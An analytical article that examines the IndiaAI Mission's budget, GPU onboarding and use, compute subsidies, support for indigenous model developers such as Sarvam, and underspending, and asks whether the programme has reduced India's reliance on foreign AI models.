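# The IndiaAI Mission: what Rs 10,372 crore has bought and whether India relies less on American AI models

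## What the IndiaAI Mission is and what it promised

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's programme to develop artificial intelligence in India. The Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years. A crore is 10 million, so this is about 104 billion rupees, or roughly $1.25 billion at the exchange rate of the time. The mission funds computing power, Indian AI models, datasets, applications for public bodies, training places, start-ups and AI safety work.

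The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) answers for the Mission in Parliament. A unit named IndiaAI runs the Mission. The unit is an "independent business division" of the Digital India Corporation, a company under the ministry. Abhishek Singh, an additional secretary at MeitY, was the Mission's chief executive when Outlook Business interviewed him for *IndiaAI Mission Set to Simplify the Common Man's Life Just Like UPI*.

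Whether the Mission has worked depends on which promise it is judged against. The Cabinet promised chips, models and trained people. Officials now also speak of making India less dependent on foreign technology, which for AI models mostly means technology from American companies. Reducing that dependence is harder to achieve and much harder to measure.

### Models, chips and weights

A foundation model is a large AI model that its developer trains on broad data so that others can adapt it to many tasks. The best-known kind is the language model behind a chatbot. A language model is in effect a very long formula that takes text, cut into short pieces, and calculates a probability for every piece that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A multimodal model handles images or sound as well as text.

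Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the formula. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that the Mission supports, has released a model with 105 billion of them. A developer training a model from scratch starts with random values, which produce gibberish. A program then predicts the next piece of a real text, measures how wrong the prediction was, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. After many repetitions over enormous quantities of text, the predictions become good enough for the model to write an essay or answer a question.

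The arithmetic in each step is mostly multiplication and addition, but there is a huge amount of it, and much of it can be done at the same time. Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are chips that engineers first designed for drawing images on a screen. They can do thousands of these calculations at once, and most developers train their models on them. GPUs are also needed after training, because running a model means using its fixed parameters to compute an answer to every question users ask. At two bytes per parameter, the parameters of a 105-billion-parameter model take up about 210 gigabytes of memory, while one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes.

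Developers also call the parameters "weights". An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published, so anyone can download it, run it on their own machines and train it further. The leading American companies keep their best models closed, and customers use them over the internet. A supplier or its government can cut off access to a closed model at any time, but they can't take back copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

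Open weights also make the word "indigenous" ambiguous, because an Indian company could take a Chinese or American open-weight model, train it a little more on Hindi text and give it an Indian name. MeitY is aware of the difference. When it launched the Chariot-1 models in late November 2026, it described them as the product of "pre-training from scratch in India", according to ProKerala's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The government calls a model that Indians develop and control "sovereign".

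### Seven pillars and their money

The Cabinet decision, published on the prime minister's website, PMINDIA, divides the Mission into seven programmes that officials call pillars. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state at MeitY, gave the sum for each pillar in a reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, on 20 December 2024 (MeitY, *Progress of IndiaAI Mission*, 2024). The shares below are calculated from his figures.

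| Pillar | Purpose | Rs crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | GPUs for start-ups and researchers, and a marketplace for AI services and ready-trained models | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | Indian large multimodal models, and specialised models for critical sectors | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | Funding for AI start-ups from idea to commercial product | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
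| FutureSkills | More AI courses at universities, and Data and AI Labs in smaller cities | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development | AI tools for problems that ministries and state departments put forward | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | A single site for non-personal datasets | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | Tools, checklists and guidelines for responsible use | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | | 102.69 | 1.0% |
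| **Total** | | **10,371.92** | **100%** |

Compute and models together take 63 per cent of the budget. Safe & Trusted AI gets a fifth of what the Mission set aside for its own overheads and contingencies, and datasets get less than a twentieth of what compute gets. Sahdev (2026) criticises the split between compute and data in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, comparing GPUs to a stove and data to ingredients, and argues that India is subsidising the one input that gets cheaper by itself.

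The Mission uses its compute allocation to subsidise approved projects' use of GPUs that private companies supply, rather than to buy chips itself. The Cabinet wanted the capacity "built through public-private partnership", and MeitY did this by inviting cloud companies to offer AI services. It opened applications on 16 August 2024 and had 19 bids when it closed them on 28 November. When officials speak of GPUs that the Mission has "onboarded", they mean chips that companies have offered through it.

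*Cabinet Approves Over Rs 10,300 Crore for IndiaAI Mission* (2024), the ministry's release through the government's press office, the Press Information Bureau, on the day of the approval, described the Innovation Centre as "a leading academic institution" that would keep top researchers and lead the development of models. The government has since turned to outside teams for its foundation models. A later paper from the bureau reports more than 500 proposals and 12 chosen developers in the first two phases, including Sarvam, the IT company Tech Mahindra's Maker's Lab and BharatGen, a group led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay. The government had selected 20 proposals by the summer of 2026. The applicants keep the intellectual property, so the state will not own the sovereign models it is helping to pay for.

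### Which promises anyone can check

In December 2024, two members of Parliament tried to find out what the Mission had committed to. Shashank Mani asked in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, for its targets and for any mechanism to ensure its effectiveness. Prasada answered all of Mani's questions together in MeitY's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024). The document goes through the pillars and adds a page on India's part in international AI bodies. It contains no mechanism for checking results.

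Nine days later, Rajani Ashokrao Patil asked in the Rajya Sabha how much of the money each pillar had used and when the planned GPUs would be in place. MeitY gave the allocations and the tender dates, but did not say how much had been spent or when the GPUs would be in place.

Three commitments in these documents have numbers. The best known is the Cabinet's "10,000 or more" GPUs. On the official count, the Mission passed that target long ago and had onboarded more than 38,000 by early 2026. MeitY also planned 27 Data and AI Labs and named the town for each. The government told Parliament in July 2026 that all 27 existed, according to the news agency ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The third commitment was to offer fellowships each year to 400 undergraduate and 500 master's students of engineering. MeitY gave no total for doctoral students, though it had asked the 50 top-ranked research institutes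 to take new scholars.

The promise about models is much less specific. The Cabinet wanted "indigenous" large multimodal models, and Prasada's replies add that developers would train them on "India-specific data". Neither version specifies the number of models, their size, a performance standard, a release date or a number of users, and neither defines "indigenous". A modest model that nobody uses would satisfy the wording, and on a generous reading, so would a foreign open-weight model with some additional Indian training.

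Outsiders have had to choose their own way to measure the mission's progress. *From Proposals to Products*, by the policy institute IMPRI, compares the models released by February 2026 with the 20 proposals the government selected. The comparison is sensible, but officials set that number later, when they chose which proposals to accept, and a programme that accepted fewer and released the same number of models would score better.

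Most of the other pillars also lack numerical targets. Start-up finance had almost a fifth of the money but no stated number of companies to fund, and by December 2024 it had held "multiple rounds" of consultation. The application pillar had drawn 900 entries to an innovation challenge in health, farming, governance, climate and learning disabilities, but MeitY set no target for how many should be put into use. The dataset pillar had a plan and a feature list, drawn up after a look at platforms such as Hugging Face, the American site where developers share models. The resulting repository, AIKosh, held 7,541 datasets in February 2026, but the 2024 plans gave no target to compare that with.

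### Was replacing foreign models ever the goal?

Self-reliance was part of the Mission from the first day. The Cabinet decision ends with the aim of ensuring India's "tech sovereignty", and the ministry's release of the same evening lists "technological self-reliance" among its aims. Neither text mentions foreign models. Both are mostly about access: cheaper computing for start-ups, better data, more graduates, and AI for social good.

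Officials were divided over whether India needed its own models. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said in an Outlook Business interview, *MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*, that one camp wanted to use open-source models and concentrate on applications. He said the debate shaped the Mission, and that the government deliberately started the model pillar later than the rest. A consensus then formed that open-source models were essential but that India also needed its own, for "representation and long-term resilience". Representation presumably means Indian languages and Indian life. Resilience is more closely related to foreign supply, since a country needs it only if someone might cut that supply off. Krishnan also argued that an Indian model must compete globally to succeed, a stricter condition than any the Cabinet wrote down.

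The language became more direct in 2026. A government paper published by the Press Information Bureau in February lists "reducing dependence on external model ecosystems" as a benefit of sovereign models. In June the US government restricted access to some advanced AI. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) linked the restriction to a warning of "technological colonisation" from Vivek Raghavan of Sarvam, whose company sells an alternative to foreign AI. By November the government was considering whether to ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to put Indian models first and avoid foreign frontier systems (the most capable general models available), according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

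In 2024 the Cabinet promised the capacity to build AI models, but it did not promise to reduce India's reliance on American ones. The government now gives reducing that reliance as a reason for building Indian models, so it is fair to ask in 2026 whether the Mission has done so.

### Where the figures of November 2026 come from

The Financial Express assessed the Mission's progress in November 2026 and cited more than 45,000 GPUs, 237 projects with subsidised compute, 62 prototypes and 20 deployed solutions. Three of the four figures come from answers ministers gave in Parliament that summer.

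The July reply already included the 237 projects, along with 93.18 lakh (about 9.3 million) approved GPU hours. A GPU hour is the use of one GPU for one hour. Prasada repeated both numbers to the Lok Sabha in August and added the 62 prototypes and 20 solutions, as ANI reported in *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). At the end of October, EconoTimes' *India Identifies 762 Government Problem Statements for Potential AI Solutions* (2026) cited a government factsheet that still gave the prototypes and solutions "as of August 2026". The November figures for projects, prototypes and solutions therefore dated from July and August.

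The GPU total comes from a different source. ANI's account of the August reply doesn't include one, and the official figure early in the year was the 38,000 already mentioned.

The prototypes and solutions came out of 11 hackathons and innovation challenges, and ANI's report does not connect them to the 237 compute projects. The four numbers therefore don't measure successive stages of one pipeline, from chips to projects to prototypes to services, and dividing 20 by 237 does not give a success rate.

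The "20 indigenous AI models" in ANI's headline are 20 proposals that the government has agreed to support, and the models already launched come from only some of them. ANI also described the proposals inconsistently, calling 12 of them large language models in its July report and the same 12 large multimodal models, which the Cabinet had asked for, in its August report.

### Four tests

Much of the disagreement about the Mission comes from people answering different questions with the same numbers. It helps to keep four apart.

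1. **Was the input provided?** This covers GPUs in working order, money paid out and datasets online. Announcements run ahead of deliveries here. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported some 17,300 GPUs in place when the government had approved 34,333.
2. **Was it used, and by whom?** Sanctioned hours are permission to use a chip. Only consumed hours count as use. The companies that supply the GPUs may also have other customers in mind: they were likely to offer capacity to firms abroad, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).
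3. **Did it yield working models and services?** For a model, the evidence is a release that outsiders can run and examine. For a public service, it is people using it after the pilot has ended.
4. **Did these replace foreign ones?** Someone who would otherwise have used a foreign model has to be using an Indian one. To know that, one needs usage figures for both, and companies rarely publish them by country.

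Sarvam shows how much the answers can differ. It received preferential access to GPUs and has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which the government counts among the Mission's results. In November 2026 the company announced an inference layer, a service that runs models for customers. The models were to include several open-weight ones from China, so a business could be a customer of the Mission's best-known beneficiary without using an Indian model.

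In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan say it is fair to ask what a company owes in return for public support, but they put more of the blame on policy. They would judge India's AI effort by the depth of the industry around such companies rather than by how many firms the government selects or how much computing power it gives them.

A company can sell both its own models and Chinese ones, so the announcement does not prove that Sarvam's models have failed. Running a Chinese open-weight model on an Indian company's servers also creates a different kind of dependence from subscribing to a closed American one, because the developer cannot withdraw the copy. If Sarvam's customers leave an American service for a Chinese model, India will rely less on American AI but no less on foreign AI overall.

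## The GPU count and how much of the capacity is used

By June 2026 the Mission had counted about 45,000 onboarded GPUs. It can count a chip months before the company that offered it installs it, and even longer before anyone trains a model on it.

### How a researcher gets a GPU

Business Standard reported in August 2024 that the tender required each bidder to offer at least 1,000 AI chips through its own cloud service. Of the 19 bidders, 13 passed a first check and presented their plans to a technical committee. Ten of those qualified, and officials opened their price bids on 22 January 2025, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The ten included Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, E2E Networks and Yotta Data Services.

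The companies bid separately for each type of chip. The company that quoted the lowest hourly price for an Nvidia H100, for instance, won a place on the panel for that chip, and the others could join only by matching that price. Officials call the lowest bid "L1" and admission to the panel "empanelment". Empanelment lasts 36 months and can be extended by 12 if both sides agree. The chips offered ranged from the H100 and its successor, the H200, which developers use to train large models, to small ones such as Nvidia's L4, which are better suited to running a finished model. A few came from AMD, Intel and Amazon.

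The portal opened in March 2025. Start-ups, small companies, researchers, students and public bodies use it to apply for GPU hours. IndiaAI checks whether they are eligible and how much subsidy they need, and examines large requests more closely. An approved user then rents the chips from one of the companies at the L1 price. The Mission pays up to 40 per cent of the bill and the user pays the rest.

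In the first round E2E Networks made the lowest bid for the H100 SXM, the version for servers with many linked chips, at Rs 170 an hour on demand or Rs 130 on a 12-month reservation. MeitY put the on-demand market price at Rs 480, a discount of 65 per cent. For a server with eight of the same chips MeitY gave a discount of 88 per cent, although E2E's price was simply eight times the price of one. The discount was larger because MeitY put the server's market price at Rs 11,208, nearly three times the market price of eight single chips. The bids were low, but the percentages are not a reliable guide to how low.

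Ashwini Vaishnaw, the cabinet minister for MeitY, told the Lok Sabha in July 2025 that a GPU on the portal cost about Rs 65 an hour on average and an H100 Rs 92, the news agency IANS reported in *IndiaAI Mission*. Both look like prices after the subsidy. The government had given an average L1 price of Rs 115 in a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025) that March, and the user's 60 per cent share of that is Rs 69. By May the L1 price of an H100 SXM was Rs 153, according to veda.ng, a personal site that compiles official figures on the Mission, and 60 per cent of that is almost exactly Rs 92. A start-up that rents H100s to train a model therefore pays about 40 per cent more than the advertised average, because the average includes many weaker chips.

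Outlook Business reported in 2025 that the Mission covers all computing costs for developers of foundation models and keeps the 40 per cent rate for other work. But the same report lists a subsidy for Sarvam of Rs 98.68 crore on a bill of Rs 246.71 crore, which is 40 per cent, not the full cost. According to veda.ng, the press has also described the support for Sarvam as debentures that may convert into a government stake of 1 to 2 per cent in the company. The contract is not public, so it is unclear how much of the bill is covered by a grant.

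### Who pays for an idle chip

The companies buy the chips, own them and run them in their own data centres. Yotta, for example, promised the Mission 9,216 GPUs, including 8,192 H100s, through Shakti Cloud, which it also sells to ordinary businesses (Outlook Business' *Yotta to Provide Over 9,000 GPUs in Support of India AI Mission*). Under the 2024 terms, IndiaAI had to pay only for services that approved users had used, and only up to the approved subsidy. The invitation was not an offer to buy anything under those terms.

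So an idle GPU cost the government nothing. But its owner had already paid for it, and AI chips lose value quickly as faster ones come out, so a company whose chips had no users in the first year of a three-year term risked losing money.

This arrangement was prudent for the taxpayer, and it helps explain how the Mission passed its target so early, since the government could add thousands of GPUs to the count without paying for any of them. It may also explain why a parliamentary committee reviewing MeitY's budget for 2026-27 raised delays in procuring the promised 10,000 GPUs (*IT committee flags funding cuts and delays*), although ministers had been reporting more than 30,000 since the previous summer. The members may have meant chips that the state had bought or that users could access, rather than chips that companies had offered.

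### From 34,381 to 62,000

The official count has grown unevenly, and the totals in circulation cover different things.

| Date | GPUs | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 14,517 | First-round chips on offer at L1 prices |
| May 2025 | 34,333 | Chips from the first two rounds of bidding |
| June 2025 | about 17,300 | Chips in place in data centres |
| July 2025 | 34,381 | "Onboarded" chips from 14 companies |
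| March 2026 | 38,231 | "Onboarded" chips |
| June 2026 | about 45,000 | Total in the press, basis unstated |
| 2026 | 62,000 | The earlier 38,000 and a further 24,000 that MeitY had reportedly added |

In May 2025, Vaishnaw announced 15,916 more GPUs on top of 18,417 from the first round, according to NeGD (2025), the government's e-governance division. Growth then slowed. *Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) cites Vaishnaw as putting capacity at "nearly 40,000" in September 2025. Six months later, Prasada told the Lok Sabha that the exact figure was 38,231, IANS reported. Either the September figure was too high or the Mission had added almost no GPUs in half a year.

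In February 2026 Vaishnaw promised another 20,000 GPUs "in the coming weeks" (NeGD's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026)). By the end of June the total in the headline of Organiser's *India unveils 12 semiconductor projects worth Rs. 1.64lakh crore* (2026) was 45,000, so roughly a third of the new chips had reportedly arrived. The figure of 62,000 is hard to reconcile with 45,000 unless it includes chips that companies had offered but not yet listed, so it is best read as a total of offers and announcements.

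Only the June 2025 figure is for installed GPUs. At that time Jio Platforms and CtrlS Datacenters, two of the ten companies from the first round, had installed none of theirs. CtrlS had shown officials its purchase orders but had not started to connect its systems to the portal, according to Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission*. Both companies still had until 7 August to install the chips. No later installed total seems to be public, although the programme publishes an exact count of onboarded GPUs.

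Figures on use have come out only through the press. TelecomLive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* (2026) reports that only a fifth of the GPUs on the portal were in use in March 2026. Veda.ng gives fuller figures, which The Economic Times took from a letter IndiaAI had sent to the companies supplying the GPUs. The companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, of which IndiaAI had assigned 12,638 to users. The users were running 7,418, or 22 per cent of the total committed. MeitY has not published the letter, but the two reports agree, perhaps because they share a source.

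About 5,200 GPUs had approved users but were not running, so weak demand explains only part of the underuse. IndiaAI seems to have expected slow starts, because the portal's public register has a column for each applicant's start deadline.

"In use" here means in use through the Mission. Companies can rent their other chips to ordinary customers, and may have done so with some of the remaining 78 per cent.

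### What 93.18 lakh hours amount to

The government has not said how many of their 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) sanctioned GPU hours the 237 projects have consumed.

In March, Prasada broke down the 190 projects by type of user. Government bodies had 78, or 41 per cent. Start-ups and small companies had 46, and early-stage start-ups another 30. Academics and researchers had 27, students five and early-stage researchers four. The breakdown counts projects regardless of how much computing each one uses, so it doesn't show who gets most of it.

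The sanctioned total of 9.318 million GPU-hours is enough to run about 1,064 GPUs day and night for a year (8,760 hours), and the average project has enough for four or five. Over a year, 45,000 GPUs would supply 394 million hours, so the sanctioned total is 2.4 per cent of that capacity. It is 6 per cent of the annual capacity of the 17,300 GPUs that were in place in June 2025. Both percentages slightly overstate use, because they compare approvals made over more than a year, which users may not have taken up, with a single year's capacity.

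The official total of 9.318 million GPU-hours must leave out a lot of computing. If users were running 7,418 GPUs in early 2026, they would have used that many hours in 52 days.

Some of the capacity went to Sarvam, which was to have 4,096 H100s for six months, according to Indian Startup News' *Sarvam AI to receive access to more than 4,000 Nvidia GPUs*. That comes to 17.9 million GPU hours, nearly twice the 93.18 lakh (9.318 million) hours the government says it has sanctioned for all 237 projects together. The bill of Rs 246.71 crore confirms the size of the allotment, since it works out to about Rs 138 an hour and the lowest first-round bid for an H100 SXM on a six-month reservation was Rs 139. The government's total therefore cannot include all of Sarvam's allotment, and it most likely leaves out the other model builders' as well. Ministers have not explained this in the replies that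 ANI reported.

The subsidy figures support the same conclusion. At the advertised rate of Rs 65 an hour, the sanctioned hours are worth about Rs 61 crore. If Rs 65 is only the user's share, their full price is nearer Rs 107 crore, based on the average L1 price of Rs 115 an hour. Yet the compute subsidy had passed Rs 1,100 crore by early 2026, according to *India AI Mission*, a paper by the Takshashila Institution, a policy school in Bengaluru. More than 85 per cent of it was for companies and groups building Indian generative models, and the paper lists Sarvam, BharatGen, Soket, Gnani and Avataar among the recipients. The total on the portal's register, IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users*, has since reached Rs 1,325.87 crore.

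The Rs 1,100 crore for compute consists of promises to pay as developers use the chips, and the register lists it as "allocated". Takshashila describes it as "disbursed", but IndiaAI could hardly have paid out that much, because it had received only about Rs 401 crore from the government for all its work by 9 February 2026.

The model builders' share, 85 per cent of Rs 1,100 crore, is Rs 935 crore. If the Mission pays the full bill at Sarvam's rate of Rs 138 per GPU hour, that would buy roughly 68 million GPU hours, or about 7,700 GPUs for a year. This is close to the 7,418 reported in use, though the match may be a coincidence, since the allotments run for different periods. This estimate would put use at about 17 per cent of 45,000 GPUs, which is still low but a far better guess than 2.4 per cent.

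One discrepancy is still unresolved. The remaining 15 per cent of the subsidy is Rs 165 crore, but a 40 per cent subsidy on 9.318 million hours at the average price would cost only Rs 43 crore. Expensive chips could explain part of the difference, as could storage and other cloud services, which the companies also priced in their bids. Publishing the hours each project consumed would settle the question, and the register already has columns for each user's chips, provider and subsidy.

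For now, about a dozen model developers appear to account for most of the computing that the Mission supports. It has promised the many other users relatively little in total.

### A shortage and a surplus

In February 2026 Raghav Chadha, then speaking for the opposition Aam Aadmi Party, told the Rajya Sabha that a severe GPU shortage was holding back Indian AI more than any lack of money or talent. He called a national pool of about 34,000 GPUs very small (*GPU Shortage, Not Funds, Chokes India's AI Dreams*). Minister Jitendra Singh responded by pointing to the Mission's subsidised access and its encouragement of private investment. Within weeks, TelecomLive reported that most of the Mission's chips had no user.

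Both complaints can be true. Training a large model takes thousands of similar chips with fast connections between them, usually in one place, for weeks or months. The Mission's GPUs belong to more than a dozen companies with data centres in Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. A few hundred spare chips in each city would not help a developer who needs 4,000 in one building.

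Smaller users face different problems. TelecomLive blames slow installation, slow allocation and users' lack of money. Users can benefit from the subsidy only if they can pay the other 60 per cent of the price, which can be a large sum even at Rs 65 an hour. A start-up that wants 100 H100s for a month needs 73,000 GPU hours, which cost about Rs 67 lakh at the subsidised rate of Rs 92 an hour.

For *India's AI compute race*, Akshita Singh (2026) interviewed people in the industry about the scheme. Abhijeet Kate of the consultancy digiCloud Solutions complained of a seven-day cap on leases, which is a risk for a company in the middle of fine-tuning (further training an existing model for a particular job). Kate also said that contracts were short and future prices uncertain, while start-ups often promise their own customers a fixed price for a long time. By Kate's estimate, more than 60 per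 cent of the start-ups asking for access want the chips for inference rather than training. If that is roughly right, the cap is a serious flaw, because a chatbot needs GPUs every day for as long as it has customers.

Omprakash Subbarao, who heads FSID CORE, the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, worried more about fairness and reliability. Subbarao argued that if IndiaAI serves applicants in the order they apply, it will favour institutions that already know how to write proposals. Subbarao would give researchers in multilingual language processing and AI safety a basic allotment with very little paperwork. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India instead wanted to concentrate the subsidised GPUs on "a few deserving players", because size is an advantage in large-scale training. Judging by how the subsidy is distributed, the Mission is already much closer to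 Balaji's approach than its list of 237 projects suggests.

Subbarao also said that a major portion of the available GPUs were better for inference than for training frontier models. The first round doesn't support this, since 77 per cent of its 18,693 GPUs (a count Business Standard gave in October 2026) were H100s or H200s. Later rounds may have included a larger share of less powerful GPUs. Subbarao made a stronger point about reliability, saying that "building compute is the easy part". Researchers need guarantees that the machines will be running when they have planned to use them, and Subbarao cited past breakdowns at AIRAWAT, a separate government supercomputer for AI.

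### The government changes the terms

In October 2026, a senior official told Business Standard, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The companies had asked to sell their capacity worldwide at commercial rates, and the government had agreed so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand picked up.

This is a reasonable way to rescue the companies, which took the risk when the government would not. But it makes the GPU count a weaker measure of what India has available, because a chip rented to a firm in Singapore for a year would presumably still count as "onboarded". The officials did not say whether Indian users would get priority if demand recovered, which is the condition that matters most to a start-up.

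In the next round, for 10,000 new GPUs, the government plans to buy five years of GPU time from the winning companies and then allocate it to users as they apply. This would shift the risk of idle chips from the companies to the government.

The purchase could be an expensive risk. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years would supply 438 million GPU-hours, 47 times the number sanctioned so far for the 237 projects. At the average L1 price of Rs 115 an hour, they would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Rs 4,563 crore that the Cabinet set aside for the whole compute pillar. The cost depends heavily on which chips are used. One official gave Rs 57 an hour for Intel's Gaudi 2 and Rs 168 for AMD's MI300X as examples, and at those rates the total would be between Rs 2,500 crore and Rs 7,400 crore. Users' payments would offset some of this, but that depends on demand, which the government's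 own officials described as too low in the same month that it would be making the purchase.

The argument for five years of guaranteed time is that demand will come. Abhishek Singh, the ministry official who ran the Mission, said in March 2026 that India could need up to 200,000 GPUs once millions of people use AI (Priyadarshini, 2026, *MeitY's Abhishek Singh*). The guarantee would also address one complaint about the scheme, since IndiaAI could offer start-ups longer leases at a steady price. But it would not speed up approvals or help users who can't afford the remaining 60 per cent. If those are the main reasons that approved chips stand unused, the government will be paying for idle capacity that previously cost it nothing.

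### How large is it?

The state has also ordered its own AI system, of about 1.1 exaflops, for the National Informatics Centre's data centre at Shastri Park in Delhi, Prasada told the Lok Sabha in August 2026 (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*). An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The 40 machines of the National Supercomputing Mission, a separate and older programme, had a combined capacity of 68 petaflops, or 0.068 exaflops, in September 2026 (ProKerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026)). The new system therefore appears to be 16 times as powerful as all 40 combined.

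That comparison is probably misleading. Scientific supercomputers are normally rated on calculations with 64-bit numbers. AI models can use much shorter, less precise numbers, which chips process many times faster. An H100 manages about one petaflop with the 16-bit numbers common in training. If the Delhi system's rating is for 16-bit work, the system is about as powerful as 1,100 H100s, roughly a quarter of what Sarvam received. The system would still have an advantage over the rest of the Mission's capacity, because the government could decide who uses it without asking a cloud company.

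The largest American developers use far more GPUs. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 H100s and expanded it to about 200,000 GPUs within a year. The Mission's 45,000 GPUs, which are supplied by companies across India and include many weaker chips, amount to less than a quarter of that total. The 7,418 GPUs that the Mission's users were reportedly running are less than 4 per cent of it. Sarvam had 4,096 GPUs for six months, the largest single allotment reported in 2025, which is about 2 per cent of the Colossus total.

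## Budgets, actual spending, fellowships and start-up finance

Private companies bought the Mission's GPUs, so the number of chips is a poor measure of public spending. The budget papers show that the Mission has spent far less than planned. By 31 December 2025, almost 22 months after the Cabinet's approval, the government had spent Rs 276 crore, or 2.7 per cent of the five-year budget.

The yearly figures come from the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology's *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026). The committee, made up of members of both houses of Parliament, reviews MeitY's budget. India's financial year runs from April to March.

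| Year (Rs crore) | MeitY's request | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024-25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025-26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 (to 31 December 2025) |
| 2026-27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | not yet set in March 2026 | – |

Before the year begins, the government sets a budget estimate, the sum it plans to spend. During the year the finance ministry checks how much each ministry has spent so far and corrects the plan to a revised estimate. The actual is what the ministry paid out. A budget gives full-year actuals only for the year before the current one, so the final figure for 2025-26 should appear in the budget of February 2027.

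Even actual spending figures can overstate how much money has reached students or companies. MeitY passes much of its money to other agencies, which lose whatever they have not used by the end of March. On 3 February 2026 these agencies still held Rs 2,987 crore of that year's grants, across all of MeitY's schemes.

### Rs 800 crore was a plan

Some accounts of the February 2026 budget treated the revised estimate of Rs 800 crore as money spent. TICE News' *Budget 2026* had the heading "Only 40% Of FY26 Outlay Utilised", a figure that comes from dividing Rs 800 crore by Rs 2,000 crore. *Demand for Grants 2026-27 Analysis* (Menon, 2026), from the research institute PRS, plotted the same Rs 800 crore as "actual expenditure", though with a note explaining the substitution. Menon's conclusion that the Mission had used less than half its allocation was correct but understated the shortfall, as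 MeitY had spent 13 per cent of the original budget for the year by the end of December.

IndiaAI would have had to spend Rs 543 crore in three months to reach Rs 800 crore by 31 March, more than twice as much as in the previous nine. Spending did speed up. IndiaAI had received Rs 400.94 crore by 9 February 2026, according to veda.ng, which cites a government reply to the Rajya Sabha on 13 February. If that total covers both years, as it seems to, about Rs 125 crore arrived in under six weeks, compared with an average of Rs 29 crore a month from April to December. The government held its India AI Impact Summit in Delhi that February, which probably accounts for some of the increase. IndiaAI would still have needed Rs 418 crore in the last seven weeks of the financial year.

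The first year's actual spending, the second year's revised estimate and the third year's budget estimate add up to Rs 1,819 crore. Three of the Mission's five years therefore account for 17.5 per cent of its total outlay, assuming that MeitY spent the whole Rs 800 crore. To use up the rest, the government would have to spend almost Rs 4,300 crore in each of the last two years, more than four times the allocation for 2026-27.

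The Rs 1,000 crore allocation is half the previous budget estimate. Das (2026), in *Finance ministry cuts MeitY allocation by 17% for FY27 amid underspending*, attributed the halving to the Mission's low spending. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When India's AI Ambitions Met Fiscal Reality* described the allocation as a rise, because the revised estimate was Rs 800 crore. Rs 1,000 crore is also large compared with what MeitY had spent by December, so the smaller budget need not have held the Mission back.

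### The committee and the finance ministry

The committee questioned MeitY's officials on 24 February 2026 and presented its report on 16 March. Its chairman, Nishikant Dubey of the ruling BJP, asked them to explain the reduced allocations and the poor use of funds. The committee found it "a matter of concern" that MeitY had not persuaded the finance ministry to provide the money it wanted. This complaint was about MeitY's whole budget, not only the Mission's. The committee also asked why the Mission had spent so little.

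The committee also worried about whether India could develop a sovereign model. It cited hardware costs, delays in global supply chains, the power and water that data centres consume, and a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. It advised consulting "all stakeholders, academicians, environmentalists and budget experts". In a separate report on AI, the committee recommended speeding up the Mission, according to Vision IAS's *Standing Committee Report on Impact of the Emergence of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

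These recommendations don't address the main problem, which is slow spending. A larger allocation would not have helped a programme that had spent a third of its reduced budget after nine months, and more consultation could slow it further. MeitY told the committee that the finance ministry bases allocations on past spending, existing commitments and approved projects. By those criteria, the Mission could easily have received less than Rs 1,000 crore.

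Telecomlive's *AI plan collides with funding reality as budget halves outlay* reports that officials defended the lower allocation as part of a deliberate strategy, while experts objected that computing, datasets and applications need much higher and steadier public investment. The officials' account is hard to reconcile with the budget table, because MeitY had asked for Rs 2,000 crore and received half. If there was a strategy, it was more likely the finance ministry's than MeitY's. MeitY said it would ask for more during the year if needed.

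But MeitY's priorities may also have mattered. When the committee asked MeitY which schemes it had prioritised for 2026-27, it named electronic components, semiconductors, research and development, cyber security and a network linking research institutions, but not the IndiaAI Mission.

### Why so little money has moved

MeitY explained that the Mission had spent its early period setting up institutions, consulting, and writing guidelines. This is convincing for 2024-25, because the compute portal opened in March 2025, the last month of the financial year, so there were almost no bills to pay under the largest pillar. It is less convincing for 2025-26, when the portal was open all year, yet MeitY gave it for that year's shortfall.

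The Mission pays subsidies only after use, which explains more of the shortfall in spending because some of the money it has promised is not yet due. The subsidy allocated on the portal's register is over three times the cash that IndiaAI had received by February 2026.

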